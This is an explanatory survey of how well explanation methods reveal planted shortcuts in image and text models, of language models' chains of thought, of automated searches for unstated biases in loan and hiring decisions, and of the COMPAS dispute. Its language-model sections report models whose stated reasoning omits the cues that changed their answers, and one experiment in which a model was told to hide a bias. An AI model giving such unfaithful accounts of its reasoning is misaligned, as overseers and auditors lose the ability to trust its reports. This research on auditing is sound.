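In both experiments, a person could recognise the misleading signal at a glance. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the user does not know what to look for, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who must decide whether a hospital can use a finished model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The model relies on a hospital tag in the images, but she does not know this.

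The researchers used three image datasets: hand X-rays, which a model sorts into five age groups; knee X-rays with five grades of arthritis; and photographs of ten dog breeds. They linked one class in each dataset to a planted signal: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. For example, they pasted the tag onto every hand X-ray in the pre-puberty group.

To check that a model relied on the signal, they took images that lacked it and that the model had put in some other class. They added the signal and counted how often the model switched to the linked class $j$:

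$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl[f(x \text{ with the signal}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\bigr].$$

A model counted as relying on the signal if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

This check intervenes on the input and needs only black-box access. Someone who already suspects the tag can run it and has little need of an explanation. An explanation method would be most useful if it could suggest a signal nobody had thought of.

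### How well the attribution maps revealed the signal

Adebayo and colleagues tested four attribution methods that map the pixels that matter: the plain gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image; Guided Backpropagation, which drops negative values while computing the gradient; and Integrated Gradients. They compared maps using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images and is close to 0 for unrelated ones. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high.

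They made three comparisons:

- **Known signal.** The image contains the signal. They compare the reliant model's map with an ideal map that marks only the signal, so a high score is good.
- **Unknown signal.** The image lacks the signal. They compare the reliant model's map with a normal model's map. A high score is bad, because the reliant model would look normal.
- **False alarm.** The image contains the signal. They again compare the maps of the two models. A high score is bad, because the normal model would look as if it relied on the signal.

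The table gives the range of average scores across the three datasets. "Other three" refers to the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.

| Comparison | Tag, other three | Tag, Guided Backpropagation | Blur, other three | Blur, Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Unknown signal | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.22–0.38 | 0.64–0.71 |
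| False alarm | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.33–0.56 | 0.51–0.73 |

The maps marked the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but they mostly failed to mark the blur. Guided Backpropagation was best at finding the tag but also most prone to false alarms.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared maps from normal models and from models that relied on the tag with the ideal map for a model that relied on it. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient's similarity score was 0.76 on normal models and 0.71 on models that relied on the tag. This makes the false alarms look worse, because a user who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the model used it.

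The scores for the unknown signal are harder to interpret. Three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, so the two models' maps looked quite different, which should be encouraging by Adebayo and colleagues' own definition. They nevertheless conclude that the maps give no warning when the image lacks the tag. That is plausible, because a user with one model has no normal model to compare it with, and a difference in the maps does not reveal its cause. Comparing pairs of normal models would have shown how much their maps differ anyway.

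### Concepts and influential training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two explanation methods that do not score pixels. One of them, TCAV, measures how much the model's score for a class depends on a concept the user chooses. The user collects images that show the concept, such as X-rays with a hospital tag. The software finds the direction in the model's activations that separates these images from others, then measures how the class score changes along that direction. TCAV revealed reliance on the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for those concepts, and it gave fewer false alarms than the maps, but it did poorly on the blur. When they tested only ordinary concepts, such as the joints of the hand, the faulty model looked like a normal one.

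They also tried generating concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. The software isolated the tag as a segment in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripe or the blur.

The other method estimates which training images most influenced a prediction. An attentive user might notice the tags if the top-ranked training images all have them, but only after choosing a test image that has one. The method could also give false reassurance, because in models that relied on the signal, more of the top-ranked training images came from the same class as the test image, which people often take as a sign of a sound model.

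All of these methods need more than black-box access. The attribution maps use gradients, TCAV uses activations and gradients, and the influence estimates also use the training data. Such failures are therefore not limited to black-box methods, and these results are not direct evidence about LIME or the versions of SHAP that only query the model.

### Whether people reject a faulty model

Adebayo and colleagues then recruited 200 people, including 51 machine-learning researchers or practitioners and 52 people with no familiarity with the field. They randomly chose which participants to tell about possible spurious signals. All participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

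| Explanation | Normal model, no hint | Normal model, hint | Faulty model, no hint | Faulty model, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only TCAV led people to reject the faulty model, and only when they had the hint and the signal was visible. TCAV requires someone to choose the concept to test, so it helped most when a direct test was also possible.

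"Ineffective" is slightly too strong for these results. Without the hint, each explanation lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, and Adebayo and colleagues mark these conditions as statistically significant. Explanations seem to have made people a little warier of the faulty model, although those who saw influential training images were equally wary of the normal one. The medians are coarse, and people who had the hint but no explanation rated the faulty model above the normal one.

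Other studies suggest that the result depends on what people are asked to do. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) repeated the test with wolves and huskies, but asked participants to predict the biased classifier's decisions on new images. Three methods helped significantly: SmoothGrad; Grad-CAM, which uses gradients and activations; and Occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes. Occlusion needs only black-box access. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the control group saw a map unrelated to the model, so the improvement did not come merely from seeing a map. None of the methods helped when the same researchers tested them on a classifier's mistakes on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

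A meaningless explanation can increase people's trust in a model. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts with a model's help. Highlighting random words made people trust the model's predictions more, though highlighting the words that mattered to the model had a larger effect.

People can also fail to act on an explanation that reveals the problem. In a randomised trial by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians used an AI model to help diagnose nine hospital patients from written cases. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw the model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when clinicians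 saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points with a deliberately biased model's predictions, and explanations did not prevent the harm. Yet University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the explanations highlighted irrelevant details, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

### Information that people cannot see

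In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion than Adebayo and colleagues by replacing the human reader with a trained classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to tell which kind an explanation came from, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, where 50% is no better than guessing.

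The score has a basis in information theory. If the classifier were ideal, its average loss would be

$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS},$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different the two sets of explanations are. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead because real classifiers often fell short of this ideal.

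The planted signal was a small square, a stripe or noise, added to images from two collections of computer-drawn shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The table gives the range of scores across the three signals. "Unrelated images" lack the signal and do not belong to the class linked to it.

| Explanation | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
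|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 72–83% | 59–69% | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 71–86% | 68–87% | 62–84% |
| Concept extraction | 71–74% | 58–65% | 57–72% | 56–64% |

For 3dshapes, the classifier could almost always identify a faulty model from the attribution map of an unrelated image, even though a person would see nothing wrong in the map. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain substantial information about a model's reliance on a signal, but in a form that people cannot perceive.

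They also criticise the earlier measures of similarity. In a toy task, they compared perfect attribution maps with maps of pure noise. On the test for a known signal, the perfect maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965, so the measure hardly distinguished them. The Explainer Divergence Scores were 82% for the perfect maps and 51% for the noise. This is a good reason not to read much into the absolute size of a similarity score, though it doesn't affect the ratings from the user study.

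The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether a person with one model would notice a problem. Cardozo and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled explanations from 140 models, half of which relied on the same signal the classifier was later tested on. An engineer who could produce such a training set would already know which signal to worry about. The classifier can also use any regularity that separates the two groups of models, so it may correctly classify a model as faulty without indicating what the model relies on. Before the method could be used for unknown signals, someone would have to show that a classifier trained on some signals can recognise reliance on others.

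### Tests of LIME and SHAP

Black-box methods have done better in some planted-cause tests, especially when the signal was a word. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten words in any book or DVD review. LIME's explanations included more than 90% of those words on average. This figure does not account for unused words that LIME also listed.

In a more demanding test, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025, *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. In some training reviews, they replaced the actor's name with one that appeared only in positive reviews or one that appeared only in negative reviews. The model learned this shortcut even when only 0.3% of the reviews contained such names. It classified 84% of positive reviews correctly with the original name, but only 54% with the "negative"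 actor's name.

Eshuijs and colleagues then checked whether explanations gave the planted name a higher score than a random name in the same review. LIME separated the two much better than Integrated Gradients did, despite needing only black-box access. Their new method, which traces the work of individual model components, ranked the names as well as LIME did. It also left a clearer gap between the two sets of scores, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off, and needed one run of the model instead of LIME's 3,000. However, the researchers already knew to look at the names, and they did not test whether a reader would have picked out the actor from all the other words.

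A method that finds one kind of planted word may miss another. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) tested gradient methods on several kinds. One method, which multiplies each gradient by the input, found a single planted word in film reviews with a precision of 1.0. Its precision fell to 0.35 when the word mattered only if another word was also present.

On tabular data, LIME and SHAP tend to name a sensitive feature when a classifier relies on it and is not designed to hide this. *SHLIME* (2025) tries to get the same result with classifiers that are designed to hide it, like those of Slack and colleagues.

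A black-box method that scores concepts instead of pixels also did well. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained image classifiers with a planted shortcut at eleven rates, from 0% to 100%. As the classifiers relied more on the shortcut, the method's scores for the real concepts in the images fell. The correlation between the two trends was 0.85 on one dataset and 0.82 on another. A user would still need something to compare the scores with, and could not tell from falling scores for real concepts which shortcut had replaced them.

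### Knowing the data is not the same as knowing the model

Some experimenters choose which features in a dataset are informative and assume that the model has learned to rely on them. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) shows that this assumption can fail. Its artificial dataset had three informative features and seven redundant ones derived from them. When the redundant features contained little noise, LIME's explanations disagreed with the list of informative features but agreed much better with the model's own ranking. The explanations correctly reflected the model's reliance on the redundant features, but a test that compared them only with the list would have counted them as wrong.

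The same problem affects suppressors, features that have no statistical link with the outcome but help the model to interpret another feature. Suppose a skin sensor's reading $x_1$ is the sum of a patient's fever and the warmth of the room, and $x_2$ records the warmth of the room. A model that computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2$$

recovers the fever exactly. Room temperature says nothing about who has a fever, but the model needs it.

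Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, treat credit for suppressors as a false positive and offer a correction for LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that only queries the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that many popular methods give suppressors credit, though whether Shapley values do may depend on how the analyst fills in missing features. The correction makes sense for a doctor looking for signs of disease, but for an auditor who wants to know what the model uses, crediting the suppressor was correct, because changing $x_2$ changes the output.

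### Conspicuous signals

A method may find a planted signal only because it stands out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained models to distinguish cats from dogs in three settings. In one, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to predict the class. In another, it appeared on half of each, and in the third it was absent. They tested five attribution methods, including Gradient SHAP, a version of SHAP that uses gradients.

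All five methods gave the watermarked area about twice the image's average importance, whichever setting the model came from. For models from the first two settings, whether the test image had a watermark explained 61% to 70% of the variation in this score, and whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge-detecting filter that does not use the model.

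In a well-known case, an attribution map highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, and researchers concluded that the method had exposed the model's shortcut. The results of Clark and colleagues undermine this common inference, because they suggest that the map might have highlighted the watermark even if the model had not used it.

The experiment by Clark and colleagues is strong evidence that these maps cannot distinguish a learned shortcut from a distracting mark, but weaker evidence that they misidentify what affected a particular output. Models trained without watermarks performed somewhat worse on watermarked images, so the watermark affected their outputs even though they had not learned to associate it with a class. Some of the highlights may therefore have been correct. Clark and colleagues did not compare the importance scores with the effect of removing the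 watermark from each image. They also did not test LIME or the versions of SHAP that only query the model.

### From planted signals to natural ones

Planted signals are usually stronger and simpler than those that models pick up by accident. Adebayo and colleagues compared models that almost always follow the signal with models that almost never do, and left out the models in between. Eshuijs and colleagues object that earlier tests on text used only extreme shortcuts. When they planted each name in 0.1% of the training reviews and had it match the label 80% of the time, accuracy on the misleading reviews fell by only 4%. An explanation method may therefore expose a shortcut that decides nearly every case but miss one that changes a few close decisions.

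Natural signals can also lack a clear location or name. Adebayo and colleagues mention a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Scanner type resembles the blur more than the tag, and the maps could not reveal the blur. But an experienced radiologist might suspect the scanner without a hint, whereas most participants in the user study were not experts in the classifier's task. The planted tests therefore can't give a detection rate for real audits.

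Tests on natural features, rather than planted ones, answer a narrower question. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) examined models that predict how a shipment will travel. Removing the five features that SHAP ranked highest changed 22.5% of the predictions, and removing LIME's top five changed 17.8%, compared with 5.2% for five random features. Both methods therefore picked out features that the models used. The test does not show whether the methods found every important feature, or whether those they found were a sound basis for the predictions.

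A clean explanation is also weak evidence that a model has stopped using a shortcut. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) planted a coloured patch, a telltale background or a colour cast in pictures of clothing, then trained some models with a penalty for attribution maps that highlighted areas outside the clothing. The penalty increased the share of importance on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but it raised accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer predicted the label by at most 1.6 points on average. Training on pictures with the background removed raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

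*UNMASK* (2026) studies signals that nobody planted. It starts with a list of suspicious cues in text and searches the real training data for cases where a cue is present but the correct label is not the one that usually goes with it. If the classifier still predicts the usual label, and does so more often than when the cue is absent, the cue goes on to a further test with edited texts. This screening needs the training data, but an auditor with only black-box access could try the same comparison on other labeled cases, if enough of them contain the cue without its usual label.

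## Language models: the reasons they state and the input changes that move them

A language model can give a fluent answer when asked why it turned down a loan application. Many models also write out their reasoning before they decide, which researchers call a chain of thought. Both are a new kind of black-box explanation, because the model that makes the decision also writes the explanation. Researchers often rely on them. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought and estimated that 21.7% made central claims that would fail if the text did not reflect the model's actual reasoning.

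### Stated reasons that omit what moved the answer

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested the reasons that models give for their answers by arranging the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that option for new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the explanations never mentioned the position and instead justified whichever answer the model had picked.

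Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, repeated this kind of test on reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The test has four steps.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice exam question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue added, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep only the questions for which the model switched to the cued answer.
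4. Have another language model judge whether the reasoning says that the cue influenced the answer. Repeating the cue is not enough.

The table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged the cue.

| Cue | DeepSeek reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | Qwen reasoning model | Best model without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 59% | 68% | 47% | 13% |
| A black square that marks the right answer in the examples | 25% | 35% | 17% | 3% |
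| A long argument for one option | 34% | 47% | 16% | 2% |

Reasoning models did much better, but no model did well when the cue was a user asking "Are you sure?" Nearly all of them changed their answers without saying that the question had prompted the change.

The evidence that stated reasons omit causes itself comes from querying the models, since comparing answers with and without the cue is an input intervention. The comparison has some noise. Chua and Evans found that randomness and small changes of wording made models switch answers 1% to 5% of the time, compared with 10% to 30% for most cues. So in some of the switched cases, the cue may have had no effect, and reasoning that left it out would have been correct.

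Later studies found that models vary widely in how often they acknowledge hints that influenced them. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the same six kinds on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a newer model from the developer of DeepSeek-R1.

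Reading these numbers as a trend is risky because they depend on how researchers define an acknowledgment. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rate also depends on which text a reader sees, since a keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers.

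*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also points out that a model may mention a hint only to compare it with an answer it has already reached, so neither a mention nor its absence reliably shows whether the reasoning is faithful. Barez and colleagues accept that such tests may overstate the problem, but they also describe failures that involve no hint. Researchers who examined the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate from memorised patterns with an exact calculation, but when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits as taught in school.

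An explanation can leave out some details and still be useful. For someone auditing a lender, an omission matters when the missing feature changes decisions about people.

Asking a model to predict its own behaviour may not help either. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own answers, and also trained each model on the same data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the experiment gave no evidence that a model knows anything about its own decisions that an outsider could not learn by querying it.

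### Searching for causes that the model does not cite

An auditor who distrusts the stated reasons can change the input and see whether the decision changes, as Bilodeau and colleagues advise. The hard part is choosing which changes to try. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this choice in *Biases in the Blind Spot* and tested seven models released in 2025. The models decided whether to interview job candidates (1,336 résumés), approve loans (2,500 synthetic applications) and admit students (1,500 synthetic applications). Each model wrote out its reasoning and ended with a yes or a no.

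1. **Propose concepts.** Software sorts the cases into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 cases, but not the decisions about them, and lists concepts that might sway a biased person, such as gender or tone.
2. **Write pairs.** A second language model edits each case twice. One version adds or strengthens the concept, and the other removes it or replaces it with an opposite.
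3. **Check the pairs.** A third language model rates a sample of the pairs. The concept stays only if at least 75% of them change nothing else that is likely to affect the decision.
4. **Remove concepts the model openly uses.** If the tested model cites a concept as a reason in more than 30% of its responses to a sample of the original cases, the software drops that concept.
5. **Compare decisions.** The tested model decides both versions of each case, and a statistical test looks for a consistent difference.
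6. **Check the reasoning again.** The software also drops a concept if the model cites it in more than 30% of the responses where the decision flipped.

Arcuschin and colleagues call whatever remains an "unverbalized bias". By "bias" they mean any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair.

The comparison in the fifth step uses McNemar's test, which ignores pairs that received the same decision twice. Let $b$ be the number of cases that the model accepts only with the concept and $c$ the number it accepts only without it. If the concept has no effect, flips in the two directions should be about equally common. The usual form of the test computes

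$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

which is large when most flips go one way. Suppose 1,000 applications produce 60 flips in favour of the concept and 30 against it. The concept raises approvals by 3 percentage points, and the formula gives 10. If the concept had no effect, a result at least this large would occur about 16 times in 10,000.

An auditor who tests 40 concepts with no effect, at the usual threshold of 0.05, should expect two false alarms. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of concepts. With 40 concepts, the threshold becomes 0.00125. The p-value in the example, about 0.0016, would look convincing for a single concept but is above this threshold.

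### What the search found

For one concept in the loan task, the two versions of each application differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Over 2,500 cases, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair with identical finances, it rejected one version, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, citing creditworthiness that outweighed the same ratio. Neither response cited religion. The model cited religion in 12.4% of all responses where the decision flipped, so "unverbalized" here means seldom cited.

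The search produced 52 such findings across the seven models and three tasks, many of them involving versions of the same concept. The shifts ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaged 3.4. Those related to gender all favoured women, and those related to race or ethnicity all favoured minority groups. Some findings involved concepts that a conventional bias audit might not have included. For example, two Gemma models approved more loans when the application used formal language, and QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, preferred job candidates who spoke Spanish.

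To test the procedure on known causes, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants and hide the bias. The procedure found 34 of 40 such biases and got the direction right every time. In 40 further trials, they told the model to state its bias openly, and the procedure correctly dropped all of those concepts. But the secret instructions told the model to "always" approve or reject certain applicants, so the result does not show how often the procedure would find a shift as small as 3 percentage points.

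The search also tests stated reasons without artificial hints. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with an ordinary model built from the same base and found almost no difference. Of the concepts that significantly affected loan decisions, the software dropped 96 of 99 for QwQ-32B and 104 of 107 for the ordinary model because the models had cited them. Both models therefore seem to have cited, at least sometimes, most of the concepts that affected their decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may be better at reporting an explicit hint than an influence absorbed in training, but one pair of models on one task is weak evidence for that.

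### An average effect of a particular edit

A finding from this search means that one kind of edit changed how often a particular model answered yes, on average across a particular set of cases. The test compares the two edited versions with each other, not with the original application, so the 3.7-point difference does not show whether mentioning a minority religion helped applicants or the alternative wording hurt them.

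The average also doesn't explain any single decision. The models ran at a setting that lets the same prompt produce different answers, and each model answered each version only once, so the two loan applications described above might have received different decisions by chance. The evidence that religion had an effect is that decisions flipped in one direction more often than in the other, by more than chance would explain.

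Querying a model repeatedly can explain a single case better. Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 responses to each prompt and had an AI agent edit the prompt to find what caused an unexpected answer. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only one of 30.

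That edit alone would show only that these particular names mattered. The agent also tried other names, and found that "upper" and "lower" caused the mistake while "multiplier" and "offset" prevented it. This supports the more general explanation that names suggesting a range misled the model. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effect of each edit and do not treat such explanations as established, because many are probably partly wrong or leave out important causes.

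Effects that pass a strict test tend to be overestimates, because chance inflates some of them enough to pass. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because their strict tests remove borderline findings, but removing those findings reduces the number of effects reported, not their sizes.

### Edits that change more than the intended concept

An edit that changes several things at once can lead an auditor to the wrong cause, even when its effect is real. In the search by Arcuschin and colleagues, the check for this problem removed 235 of 556 concepts. To vary the prestige of a candidate's school, for example, the editing model had replaced a Harvard bachelor's degree with a community college associate degree, which also changed the level of the degree. To shorten résumés, it had deleted achievements. Without the check, an auditor might have reported a bias against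 short résumés when the audited model was responding to missing qualifications.

Some doubtful pairs passed the check. In the published example of formal language, the casual applicant wants a loan for a vacation to relax and have a good time, while the formal applicant wants one so that the family can recharge. Gemma 3 27B approved the formal versions 4.4 percentage points more often, but if other pairs had similar differences, part of that gap may be due to the mention of family rather than the formal language.

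The preference for Spanish speakers also has more than one possible explanation. Some edits added experience in bilingual education or in translating technical documents, which an employer could reasonably value. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up with four languages and four models. Spanish raised interview rates by 3.5 to 5.0 percentage points, while French and German had little effect and Mandarin gave mixed results. They think this pattern points to an ethnic or cultural association, but Spanish is also more useful than French or German to many American employers. None of the effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the follow-up did not include QwQ-32B, the model with the original preference.

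Many audits that swap names to test for racial bias have the same difficulty, because a name can suggest more than race. The practice began in labour economics. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts that employers replied more often to résumés with White-sounding names than to otherwise identical ones with Black-sounding names. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites research by Gaddis showing that people also use names to infer social class, region and when a family immigrated. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) checked what models inferred from the names in their audit. The models recognised the intended race almost perfectly, and their impression of social class varied with it. When a model treats two names differently, it is therefore responding to everything the names suggest, so swapping names cannot isolate the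 effect of race.

Different signals of the same attribute can also give different results. The search by Arcuschin and colleagues produced six gender concepts for the hiring task, each with its own editing instructions. Some edits swapped pronouns, some changed first names, and others added words such as "male" before a job title. The table shows the advantage for women in percentage points. "Cited" means the software dropped the concept because the model cited it, and a dash means the search found no significant effect or did not test the concept on that model.

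| Gender concept | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4.1 | QwQ-32B | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | Cited | – | 2.8 |
| B | – | 3.0 | – | 5.1 |
| C | – | 2.8 | – | Cited |
| D | – | – | – | 3.2 |
| E | – | 2.9 | 3.7 | Cited |
| F | – | – | 3.1 | 2.8 |

An auditor who used only concept D would have reported an effect for Claude Sonnet 4 and none for the other three models. Some of this variation is probably chance, since effects of about 3 points are close to the smallest the test can detect. The wording of the edits also affects the estimates. When Arcuschin and colleagues generated the edits for one gender concept three times and tested them on Gemma 3 12B, the estimates were 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points.

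In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million prompts to test how three models' advice on health, salaries and legal rights changed when they signalled the user's race. They signalled race by name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit description, and measured how each signal shifted the answers compared with prompts that had no signal. The shifts for Black and White users were very similar when the type of signal was the same, with an average correlation of 0.98. The average correlation was only 0.66 between different types of signal for users of the same race.

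Part of the similarity between races may come from the signals' format, because the note that introduces a name or description looks the same for both groups. Even so, the choice of signal can change an audit's conclusion. Names usually produced little or no average difference between Black and White users, while dialect and explicit descriptions often produced one. In legal advice, GPT-5.2 appeared to favour Black users under some signals and White users under others. Dialect also changes the grammar of a request, so the model may be responding partly to grammar. Separating the effect of race or gender from that of accompanying features may require tests that alter the model's internal representation of race or gender.

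Audits that compare several groups can also report a disparity when none exists. Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an early draft. For each profile, they measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores across six groups of names and compared it with the gap between two runs on the same input, which reflects chance alone. The first gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial disparity. But the range of six random numbers is on average 2.25 times the range of two, so the ratio would have been nearly as high even if the names had no effect.

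### When the search finds nothing

A clean result covers only the concepts that the auditor tested. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box results depend on how evaluators design their inputs. The search by Arcuschin and colleagues never tests a concept that the first language model doesn't propose. A concept can also drop out when nobody manages to write edits that change it alone. The model did propose age for the hiring task, but the edits for age also changed the candidates' experience, so the check removed age. The hiring results therefore don't show whether the models discriminate by age.

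The search can miss the effect of a concept even when it tests that concept. With typical sample sizes, the test has an 80% chance of finding an effect of about 4 to 5 percentage points. In five repeated searches on Gemma 3 12B, the gender effect appeared every time, but a preference for minority applicants appeared only twice. Testing more concepts makes each effect harder to detect because the significance threshold becomes stricter. In a search over 281 concepts with another Gemma model, Arcuschin and colleagues found that women had an advantage of 2.2 points with a p-value of 0.003, which was not significant because the threshold was about 0.0002.

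The rule that drops any concept the model cites can hide much larger effects. In the hiring task, living near the job raised interview rates by 20 percentage points, but the software dropped this concept because the model discussed location. That makes sense in a search for hidden influences, but it would be a serious omission in an audit for discrimination. The software reported no findings for Grok 4.1 Fast in the admissions task, largely because the model mentioned applicants' backgrounds so often. It mentioned one concept related to race in 67.5% of its responses to the original applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

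The software can even count a model's denial that a concept mattered as a citation of that concept, so the search could miss a model that calls an applicant's religion irrelevant and then decides partly because of it. An auditor worried about a particular attribute can avoid this by adding it to the list of concepts, which the software allows, and reporting its effect whether or not the model mentions it. The report should also give the smallest effect the test could reliably have found.

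## Audits of deployed systems in which the cause of a disparity was disputed

Auditors of deployed systems often don't know in advance what an explanation should find, as researchers who plant a bias in a model do, and can't rewrite the inputs freely, as researchers who test language models can. They may have only a file of past scores, or photographs in which several features vary together. They can still measure a disparity (a difference in outcomes or errors between groups), but more than one cause may fit it. In the three cases below, the disparity was much easier to establish than its cause.

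### COMPAS: error rates that differed by race

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a score of how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Judges and parole boards in the United States have used it in decisions about bail, sentences and parole. Its maker, Northpointe, calculates it from 137 variables collected with a questionnaire, reports it as a number from 1 to 10, and keeps the formula secret.

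The news organisation ProPublica (2016) examined COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. It reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and mislabelled white defendants as low risk more often than black defendants. To investigate the cause, ProPublica ran a statistical test meant to separate the effect of race from those of criminal history, age and gender, and reported that race still made a difference.

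Northpointe rejected both findings. According to Humerick's *Reprogramming Fairness* (2020), the company maintained that COMPAS predicted reoffending accurately regardless of race. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, researchers from outside the company, concluded in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias.

A score can be equally accurate for two groups by one measure while its error rates for them differ widely. Suppose a rule labels everyone aged 24 or under as high risk and everyone else as low risk. In both groups, half of the younger people and a quarter of the older people reoffend. The groups differ only in their mix of ages.

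| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 24 or under | 500 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Share of people labeled high risk who reoffend | 50% | 50% |
| Share of people labeled low risk who reoffend | 25% | 25% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly labeled high risk | 40% | 14% |
| Share of reoffenders wrongly labeled low risk | 33% | 67% |

People labeled high-risk are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, which is the kind of accuracy Northpointe defended. But among people who do not reoffend, those in group A are almost three times as likely to be labeled high-risk as those in the other group, even though the rule does not use group membership.

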